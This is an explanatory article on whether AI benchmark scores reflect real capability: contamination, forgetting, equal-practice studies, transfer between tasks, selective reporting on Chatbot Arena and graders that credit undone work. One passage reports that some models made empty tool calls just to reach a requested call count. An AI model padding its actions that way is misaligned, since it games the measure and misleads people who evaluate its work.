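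The team had tracked scores throughout training and noticed nothing odd. During the later phase that included the leaked questions, the GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. The 11-point rise didn't stand out because the model also gained 9.0 points on MMLU-STEM, another science test, and 18.3 on the coding test HumanEval during that phase. The audit found no such leak for either test. Much of the GPQA gain may have been real, but nobody can tell how much without a copy of the model trained on everything except the leaked questions.

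Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models. They now check every benchmark file against its original publication instead of trusting the label, which should prevent a repeat. They also screen training data for runs of words shared with their tests. Screening alone might well have missed this leak, since the questions were paraphrased and half of the problem was in German. Outsiders caught the leak because the data were public, and they couldn't have caught it in most commercial models.

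### When garbled questions raise scores

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tried to detect contamination without using training data. They gave 12 models the same 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. In the clean condition, one copy of a model relayed the question as fully as it could to a second copy, which had to answer with a single letter. In the noisy conditions, one to nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material. The answering copy saw only their combined output.

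Damaging a question shouldn't make it easier, so Song and colleagues expected scores on the noisy questions to be no higher than on the clean ones. With one noisy rewriter, 5 of the 12 models beat their clean scores. With eight rewriters, 10 did, and with nine rewriters, 8 did. Across all the models, one rewriter turned 112 wrong answers right and 150 right answers wrong, while nine rewriters turned 180 wrong answers right and 116 right answers wrong. Song and colleagues think fragments of the damaged questions combined into cues that triggered the models' memory of the benchmark.

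Chance can explain part of this. If the noise made no difference, about half of the models would beat their clean scores by luck. But nine rewriters produced a net gain of 64 right answers. If the 296 changes had been independent coin flips, the net change would typically have been about 17 in either direction. The changes aren't fully independent, because every model answered the same questions. Each model's noisy results are also compared with the same clean baseline, so an unluckily low baseline would make that model look suspicious in all nine settings.

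A more serious problem is that nine rewriters do more reasoning than one. The answering copy could return only a letter, so nine different attempts to interpret the question may have helped it. Song and colleagues told the clean rewriter not to give the answer but mention no such instruction for the noisy ones, which may therefore have passed on hints. The clean rewriter might also have dropped details that nine others together recovered. All of these explanations, like the memory explanation, predict that more rewriters will help more.

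The experiment needs a comparison with questions written after the models' training ended. If nine rewriters helped as much on those questions, memory could not be the reason. Without that comparison, the result is weak evidence of contamination, though it does show that some scores depend heavily on how a question reaches the model. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, gained 26 points in its best noisy setting.

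### How leaked answers fade

Models also forget benchmark answers as they train on more text. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions with their answers into the training data of small models. A model with 774 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, correctly answered 49 percent of the questions it had not seen, 65 percent of those it had seen four times, and 96 percent of those it had seen 144 times. Twenty tokens per parameter is a common rule of thumb for making the best use of computing power, but developers now often train on far more, and the effect shrank as training continued. In a smaller model, even questions repeated 144 times gave no detectable advantage after enough further training on new text.

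The researchers then tried this with OLMo-7B, an earlier and larger model from the Olmo series. They showed a partly trained version the questions from four benchmarks four times each, and its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued its normal training for 13 percent of the time remaining, and 87 percent of the gain disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Weight decay, a standard part of training, helps to explain this. At each step, the algorithm slightly shrinks the model's existing weights before adding the new update. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the share of an old update that remains after T steps is

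(1 − γλ)^T

With γ at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, about 5 percent remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot the questions faster than this formula implies. They used the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data, and that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10 percent.

Those estimates leave plenty of training data that a model might still remember. Forgetting also required new text. Part of the effect persisted when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead. Models remembered questions best when the repetitions were spread throughout training, as they might be for a famous benchmark copied across many websites. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reproduced the forgetting but still found a statistically significant effect for questions repeated 144 times.

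The timing of a leak therefore matters a great deal. A question that appears a few times early in pretraining may have no effect on the final score. The GPQA questions entered Soofi S's training late, as the learning rate was falling, and the ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so neither model had much training left in which to forget them.

### Why exposure and skill can coexist

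A remembered answer adds to the score only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. Suppose that a model can solve a share p of the questions by itself and remembers the answers to a share m. If the two are unrelated, its score is

p + m(1 − p)

The table shows the result when each model remembers 20 percent of the answers.

| Score without memory | Score with memory | Points added |
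|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 12 |
| 70% | 76% | 6 |
| 95% | 96% | 1 |

The same leak adds twelve times as much to the weakest model's score as to the strongest's, so the models look closer in ability than they are.

In practice, whether a model remembers an answer is probably related to whether it could solve the question without remembering it. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data, and a good model would solve many of those anyway. But the tasks that GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered in SWE-bench Verified were nearly impossible without inside knowledge. Remembering 20 percent of the answers could add nothing to the score of the 70 percent model in the table if it could already solve all of those questions, or 20 points if it could solve none of them.

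Schaeffer and colleagues found that models can be exposed to a test without scoring much higher on it. When the training data included a single copy of the MATH test, nearly all of their models predicted its text better than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training would allow. But models trained on ten or fewer copies solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated models did.

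They also gave contaminated models further practice on MATH's separate training problems. The most contaminated models became worse at predicting the test solutions they had memorised, but in 14 of 17 conditions the practice made models better at predicting solutions to altered problems they had never seen. The heavily contaminated models appeared to deteriorate on the original test because they were forgetting answers faster than they were learning mathematics.

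## Does practice for a benchmark build skill that carries over to other tasks?

A developer can raise a model's score without showing it any test questions, by training it on thousands of other questions in the same style or by choosing pretraining text that resembles the test. If the skill-building account is right, this practice should also make the model better at other tasks, and researchers have begun to test whether it does.

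### The same practice for every model

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt named this kind of preparation "training on the test task" to distinguish it from training on leaked questions. Some developers add questions and answers to their pretraining data. Others compare data mixes by the benchmark scores of the models trained on them, as the K2 Team did. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which software ranks web documents by how closely they resemble benchmark examples and the developer uses the ranking to filter the training data.

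Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Models trained with more computing power tend to score higher, so the researchers fitted a formula that compares older and newer models at the same computing power:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older models pretrained with the same computing power, by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. These estimates account for the score a model would get by guessing and the amount of computing power at which models start to beat that score.

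The researchers then gave every model the same practice before testing it again. The practice was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already done plenty.

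The researchers also created such a lead by giving the practice to copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and further practice for both groups removed the difference.

These results suggest that the newer models had practised more for such tests, not that they used their computing power better, but they don't show that the practice was useless. If 600,000 mathematics problems teach a model to do arithmetic, the older models may really have caught up at arithmetic.

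### Learning the format or learning the subject

For MMLU, the researchers could separate the two. The usual version lists four lettered options, and the model picks a letter. A cloze version leaves out this list. Instead, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. The newer models had no detectable lead on the cloze version.

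The researchers also tried the reverse with HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions. Both are normally cloze tests, and the newer models had no lead on either. When the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 points on HellaSwag and 12 on ARC. Practice on the multiple-choice questions the researchers had used for MMLU removed both leads. Memorised answers probably don't explain the leads, because a model that remembered the answers should have done well in either format.

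So the newer models did better on MMLU mostly because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not because they knew more. This skill helps on more than one benchmark, but few jobs consist of answering such questions. Nobody ran an equivalent check for GSM8K, where the models practiced on mathematics problems and could have learned the mathematics as well as the format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practice as cheating, and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train. The comparison seems fair, since a buyer wants a model that interprets questions correctly. But practice becomes misleading when some developers do much more of it and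 readers mistake the difference in scores for a difference in knowledge. The Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models until all three families were given equal practice, after which they followed almost the same trend.

### Rankings after equal practice

If unequal practice distorts rankings, equal practice should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's practice questions, 1,464 copies in all, and compared the rankings before and after.

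Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 meaning they are identical and 0 meaning they are unrelated. After practice, the average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Two benchmarks with a τ of 0.52 rank about 440 of those pairs in opposite orders, while two with a τ of 0.76 do so for about 220. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately before practice, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 afterward.

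To check whether practice had only made the models artificially alike, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. For base models, this measure, taken before any practice, predicted the rankings after practice well, with an average τ of 0.78. Equal practice therefore seems to have revealed differences that pretraining had already created, much as schooling reveals workers' productivity in Spence's model. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

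Equal practice also removes the problem in Frankel and Kartik's model, where buyers can't tell capable models from well-prepared ones. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create contests with no Nash equilibrium, so whatever strategies developers choose, at least one of them would gain by changing its strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, in which the ranking matches the models' underlying quality.

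A ranking after practice shows how good models could become with further training, but a company that uses a model as released needs to know how good it is now. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend reporting both. Their method also works only if outsiders can train the model, which some commercial providers make difficult. They tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice benchmarks, so equal practice may do less to align rankings of large models on long tasks.

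In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) developed a way to give models equal practice without a separate practice set. Each model first trains on one question with a known answer. It then answers the benchmark's own questions several times each, and reinforcement learning rewards the answer it gives most often, whether or not that answer is correct. They applied this method to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other teams had trained further to reason about mathematics. Those versions had beaten the base model by an average of 27 points in published results, but the gap nearly vanished after all the models had practiced this way.

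Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500, one of their tests, so practice may have worked partly by helping it recall answers. The results were nearly the same when the model practised on half of MATH-500 and was tested on the other half, but it could have memorised both halves. Wang and Heckel also report a similar pattern for Llama models, which had memorised far less of the test, so memorisation is probably not the whole explanation.

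One group, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, kept its lead after all the models had practised. These models were trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, so training on good worked solutions may have given them something that light practice could not.

Even where the gap closed, the base model may have learned the same skill as the other versions, only faster. A skill that takes little practice to learn can still help with other tasks.

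### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested how mathematics practice affects performance on other tasks. They trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on the same set of mathematics problems. For one copy, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They trained the other to imitate a larger Qwen model's full solutions, using only those with correct answers.

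Reinforcement and imitation both improved the model's mathematics, raising its AIME 2024 score from 13.0 percent to 55.7 and 52.0 respectively. On LiveCodeBench, which neither version had practised for, reinforcement raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, the base model scored 69.2. Reinforcement left that score roughly unchanged at 70.0, while imitation cut it to 42.3. A survey of more than 20 existing models found the same difference between the two methods.

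*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which had already been post-trained. The table gives some of the scores. GPQA-Diamond tests science, ToolUse tests the use of software tools, and CoQA tests question answering in a conversation.

| Benchmark | Qwen: start | Qwen: reinforcement | Qwen: imitation | Gemma: start | Gemma: reinforcement | Gemma: imitation |
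|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

Imitation again did far more damage than reinforcement, although the imitation version of Qwen had the best science score. Reinforcement was less reliable than Huan and colleagues had found. The same practice made Qwen 8 points worse at using tools and Gemma 9 points better. A developer could not have predicted either result from the higher mathematics scores alone.

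Some of these changes probably reflect format rather than ability. Both imitation versions scored exactly zero on HaluEval, which asks models to spot made-up facts. Guessing would score higher, so these models probably gave answers in a form that the scoring software couldn't use. Format may also explain Qwen's 42-point gain on CoQA. Scores on CoQA depend on how closely an answer's words match a reference answer, so a base model may lose points by continuing to write after giving the right answer.

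The two studies' figures for ACPBench, a planning test, support this suspicion. Huan and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen model at 10.7, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues scored it at 54.3. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the scores were 65.4 and 66.1. The first study reports a gain of 55 points and the second a gain of 12, mainly because their scores for the untrained model differ. The smaller gain is the safer estimate of how much the model learned from the practice.

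### Why some practice carries over

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixed results with a model of how training changes the choice of method. Suppose that a language model facing a new problem tries a diagram half the time, algebra 30 percent of the time and a search through all the cases 20 percent of the time. Training on other problems favours some of these methods and eliminates the rest, but preserves the model's relative preferences among those that survive. If P is the original probability of choosing a method, S the set of surviving methods and M the set of methods that work on the new problem, the chance of choosing one that works becomes

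P(S and M) / P(S)

Suppose a model chooses a diagram 50 percent of the time, algebra 30 percent and searching 20 percent, and only algebra and searching would work on a new problem. The model has a 50 percent chance of choosing well. If training leaves it using only algebra, the chance rises to 100 percent. If training eliminates searching but keeps the ratio of diagrams to algebra the same, the chance falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. If training leaves only diagrams, the chance falls to zero. Mathematics practice can therefore help with one task and hurt another without changing how well the model carries out each method.

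In this account, reinforcement keeps every method that earns the reward, while imitation keeps only those the teacher happened to demonstrate. That would explain why imitation does more damage, and why imitating a Qwen model harmed Gemma more widely than it harmed Qwen. The researchers devised this explanation after seeing the results, so the results are not an independent test of it.

A separate experiment supports the idea that methods matter. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models gain more from practice problems on the same topic or from ones that use the same technique. For a probability problem that calls for double counting (counting the same collection in two ways), the first kind of practice would be probability problems that need another technique, and the second would be double-counting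 problems from combinatorics. They arranged 2,800 problems, covering four topics and four techniques, so that neither kind of practice could gain an advantage from a generally better set of problems. Practice with the same technique helped more in all 40 comparisons across five models.

Other studies disagree about which subjects help which. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training a small Qwen model on other subjects improved its mathematics and, to a lesser extent, its science, but that logic and puzzles improved mostly through practice on logic and puzzles. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum accuracy for models trained on mathematics, code, general reasoning or SQL (a database language). In nine of the twelve pairings of a training subject with a different test subject, the trained model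 improved on the base model. Mathematics practice carried over widely, but practice in other subjects did little for mathematics, and SQL practice made it about 4 points worse.

The two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether practice in other subjects helps with mathematics. They use different models, data and measures, so there may be no general answer. Both find that transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Both also involve reinforcement, which seems more promising than imitation even within mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. Scores on four standard benchmarks that had supplied no practice material improved only with the reinforcement stage.

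### New ability or easier access to an old one

If reinforcement learning on mathematics improves a model's coding, the training may have taught the model to reason better, or it may have made the model use reasoning it could already do but rarely tried.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a reason to favour the second explanation. When models were trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model rating the replies, their scores in mathematics and code rose almost as much as they did after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Chat requests can't have taught the models much mathematics, so most of the gain probably came from better use of what they already knew. The type of practice mattered much more for open-ended writing, which improved only when a model rated the replies, and improved more as the practice requests became more open-ended.

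Letting a model try many times can also reveal abilities it rarely uses. Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to every problem from Qwen before and after mathematics practice. On AIME 2024, practice raised the average success rate of a single try from 16 to 33 percent. But the number of problems the model solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. On AIME 2025, that number rose from 23 to 25. On BoxNet, a task the model rarely managed before practice, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 percent.

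The researchers also had a language model classify the methods in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. Practice reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.2 to 2.7. About an eighth of the practised model's answers used a method absent from the unpractised model's 16 answers to the same question, though more samples from the unpractised model might have included it.

Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make models more reliable at using methods they already have, with some exceptions on tasks they could barely do before. For a user, that added reliability still counts as transferable capability if it carries over to other work. For example, a company that processes each invoice once needs the first answer to be right, so it gains nothing from a model that gets the correct answer once in a thousand tries.

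### Coding practice and other coding tests

The experiments on mathematics used fairly small models and short questions. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding tasks from experts. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, or zero if the work broke any existing feature that the tests protected. The researchers then ran the model on six benchmarks that shared no tasks with the training set.

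| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Main difference from the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | Little |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features to build |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Unfamiliar agent setup |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, open internet |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 |
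| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | Jobs lasting hours, unfamiliar setup |

SWE-Marathon has so few tasks that its 20-point gain means five successes instead of one, which could be luck. The combined gain is too large to be luck. It also remains statistically significant on the benchmarks that came out after the team collected its practice tasks, so leaked tasks are an unlikely explanation.

The researchers compared the model's work before and after practice to see what it had learned. Before practice, its failed attempts on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, and half passed at least 86 percent of the checks for the new feature. In these attempts, it forgot a requirement, tested only the cases its code already handled, broke something that used to work, or relied on an assumption it hadn't checked. It avoided these mistakes on the tasks it solved only after practice. Such careful habits should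 also help with a company's private code.

This is the clearest evidence here for the skill-building account, but it comes from one training run by Surge AI, the company that supplied the practice tasks. Surge did not train a second copy of the model on other material, such as chat requests, to check whether these particular tasks mattered. All six benchmarks also tested coding, with software checking the results. As evidence of transfer to less similar tasks, Mehta and colleagues cite their group's earlier work, in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5 to 26.3 percent.

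### Why scores on different tests rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. In the scores that Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt collected, a single factor accounted for 70 percent of the variation before the models had equal practice and 86 percent after. Among the Qwen models alone, it accounted for 93 percent after practice. Models with more pretraining scored higher on this factor. The factor may be general capability, but these results alone don't show that improving on one test means improving on all of them.

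A common factor in benchmark scores doesn't show that practice for one benchmark builds skill that carries over to other tasks. Pupils who are good at French tend to be good at mathematics too, but French lessons don't teach algebra. The signalling account also predicts a common factor, because a capable model does well on every test, whether or not preparing for any of them improves it. Training heavily on many kinds of task would produce one too, because it would raise a developer's scores on all of them.

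Developers' skill at preparing for tests can strengthen the common factor in benchmark scores while making those scores a worse measure of capability. Suppose a model's score on each of 24 tests is the sum of its capability, its developer's general skill at preparing for tests, and something specific to that test. Let capability have a variance of 1 and the specific part a variance of 0.5. If every developer prepares equally well, the correlation between any two tests is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and one factor explains 68 percent of the variation in scores. If skill at preparation also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to capability, the correlation rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8, and the factor explains 81 percent.

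Equal practice helps rule this out because it removes most of the differences in preparation. The factor grew stronger, and base models' ability to predict new text gave nearly the same ranking before any practice, so the factor probably reflects something real that pretraining creates. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and differences in capability that large would dominate almost any set of tests. Buyers usually choose among models much closer in capability, where strengths in particular subjects may matter more than the common factor.

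### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

If models learn general programming skill, they should be able to use it in a language they have rarely seen. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and tested models on them in five languages invented mostly as curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single symbol. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like a play. All five languages can in principle express any algorithm that Python can, but GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lists more than 680,000 projects under Python, about 2,000 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

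The best of the five models tested solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the unusual languages, no model solved more than about 11 percent, even with the language's documentation. GPT-5.4 reached that score in Befunge-98, whose programs run around a two-dimensional grid, when it was given up to five attempts and error messages after each one. No model solved any problems in Whitespace. With only the documentation, or the documentation and three worked examples, models solved no problems above the easiest of four levels.

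Adding the examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with earlier work on Pyth, a language derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy from 17 to 31 percent. Models seem to transfer their skill more easily to a new language when it resembles one they know. In the rarest languages they failed mainly at the syntax, while in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 they more often failed at translating the algorithm.

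These languages are difficult both because they are rare and because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. A good Python programmer would also struggle to sort a list in Brainfuck, even with a solid understanding of sorting. The experiment therefore can't separate a lack of general programming skill from the difficulty of the languages. It does show that a perfect score in Python doesn't guarantee even modest results in another language.

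The scores also cover only models from early 2026 and before. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so current models may score higher than 11 percent. The test did not let models build their own tools, either. An agent that could run code might write a Python program to translate simpler instructions into Brainfuck, as a sensible programmer probably would.

### The assumption behind every score

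In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that inferring a capability from a score always assumes that performance on the test extends to the broader capability. The score can't support that assumption, because a model that has the capability and one that has learned only to satisfy the test look the same under the test's conditions and differ only outside them.

Kalaitzidis thinks this does more harm than ordinary gaming. People usually complain that a benchmark has drifted away from a capability everyone understands, but he says the meaning of the capability can change too. Researchers build systems to do well on a test, treat the results as progress, and gradually define the capability as whatever the test detects. Reasoning, for example, could come to mean solving problems with short answers that software can check.

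He proposes that researchers start with the claim instead of the test. They would state the capability, identify the theory of it they are relying on, and work out what a system would need in order to have it. They would then ask whether a system without those things could still pass the test. If it could, passing does not show that a system has the capability.

A buyer could object that a company with invoices only needs to know whether a model will process them correctly, not whether it truly understands accounting. For that purpose, whether practice carries over to other tasks is an empirical question, and the experimental results are mixed. Coding practice improved other coding scores, while mathematics practice helped one model use tools and hindered another.

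But the objection also applies to those experiments, because in nearly all of them "other tasks" means other benchmarks. Most of these share features such as a clear instruction, a fixed end point and automatic scoring. A model could learn to handle those features and appear to transfer its skill widely without getting much better at paid work, where instructions are often vague and nobody has written tests to score the result.

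Kalaitzidis says researchers should reject his method for designing benchmarks if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well as those designed with it. His paper applies the method to one proposal for machines that learn by themselves, but does not compare the two kinds of benchmark.

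## How can a score rise without the tasks being done?

A model with a score of 80 percent may not have done about 80 percent of the tasks, although the evidence on practice and memory depends on the assumption that it did, by whatever means. A developer can run many tests and publish only the flattering results, and the software that marks a test can give credit for work the model never did. Either can raise a score without the model learning or remembering anything.

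### Why silence should look suspicious

Two economics papers from 1981 are reassuring about selective reporting. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* show that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods tend to reveal it, even when it is mediocre and no law requires them to.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller can either prove its quality at no cost or stay silent. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average, 50, so every seller above 50 gains by proving its quality. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those between 25 and 50 now gain by proving theirs too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain, and buyers take silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

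The argument needs buyers who know that the seller has a figure, can check it, and agree on what quality means. Buyers of AI often meet none of these conditions. A developer that publishes no score on a benchmark may not have run it, and with hundreds of benchmarks available, nobody expects a developer to report scores on all of them.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers can hide low figures when buyers can't tell which sellers have one. If only half of the sellers have a figure, for example, those with figures below about 41 can gain by staying silent. The silent group then includes the sellers without a figure, who average 50, and those hiding figures that average about 21. Together they average about 41, so a seller with a 35 does better if buyers assume the group's average.

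### Twenty-seven versions before one release

A buyer who sees one score also doesn't know how many versions of the model the developer tested to get it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined this on Chatbot Arena, the voting site also known as LM Arena. The researchers combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and collected 5,800 live comparisons in early 2025 to identify unreleased models. They traced 27 of these models to Meta, which tested them shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but none to academic labs.

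In the paper's simulation of a family of versions with an average score of 1,200, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points, but the paper's summary of the same simulation gives about 100 points for testing 10. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64 percent.

Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary. Its own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a lead that would win less than 52 percent of votes, and it expects even that to fade as new votes arrive. Arena's figure covers only luck, while the simulation also includes real differences between versions.

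The researchers then tried it on the live site. Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, so the gap may be luck, but a developer can exploit that luck by publishing the higher score. With margins that wide, choosing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

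Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and Arena thinks it is good when testing helps developers find their best model. This seems fair if the public gets the winning version, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that the site didn't guarantee this.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site and, by Arena's count, had tested nine unreleased models there in 2025. Arena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, but a score chosen from ten or fewer versions would not be marked.

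Private testing also lets developers collect users' questions to train on. When the researchers made Arena data 70 percent of a training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little elsewhere, so the gain looks like test skill. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the gain on the real site could be quite different.

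### One benchmark, several ways to run it

Developers can also choose the conditions of a test. An agent's score depends on its instructions, tools, time limits and retries, and launch announcements often leave much of this out. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in the same week. Many of the figures for rival models came from leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements, so the tables were not the results of head-to-head tests, though they looked like them.

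On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9 percent for its own Opus 5 and 19.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta reported 50.3 and 46.7 percent for the same two models. Both companies' results put Opus 5 ahead, but a buyer can't tell whether it can do about a quarter of such tasks or about half.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that removing the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 percent. Most developers published scores from runs with the limits, but the published scores for the Qwen models came from runs without them.

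Leaving out a few tasks seems to affect scores less than changing the test setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that GPT-5's published score covered 477 of the 500 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covered 489. Epoch itself leaves out 16 tasks, and calculates that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points. But when Epoch upgraded its agent software, test environments and limits in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher.

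Such differences don't necessarily mean that developers' figures are inflated. Gupta and colleagues matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 comparisons using one agent setup, with small adjustments for each model family. They gave Claude models a target number of tool calls, but the same instruction led Gemini and Grok models to make empty calls until they reached the target. CAIS runs every model with the same plain setup, although that can still suit some models better than others.

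### Scores that only the developer can check

A developer that writes its own benchmark controls the questions as well as the conditions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives several examples. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported that the model scored 73.1 percent on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, against 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its previous model on an internal coding test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench.

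In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, sellers offer proof, whereas an internal score is only a claim backed by little more than the developer's reputation. Ganhotra wants developers to publish an audit trail with every score, including internal ones.

Secrecy has one advantage, since private tasks are much harder to memorise or look up. An outside tester can keep tasks private without asking buyers to trust the developer. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes one such arrangement. The firm runs 132 unpublished tasks from Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark on many companies' agents. Cognition also makes a coding agent, so even this arrangement involves an interested party.

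### Credit for work that never happened

The discussion so far covers which results reach the public. The results themselves can also be wrong, because a benchmark's checks may not show whether the model did the work.

MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated patient records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) explains that when an agent submits a new entry, the software checks the form of the agent's message and reports success, but changes no record. The grader then scores the message. The benchmark's designers disclosed this simplification. A correct message is some evidence of ability, but a high score doesn't show that any patient's record would have ended up correct.

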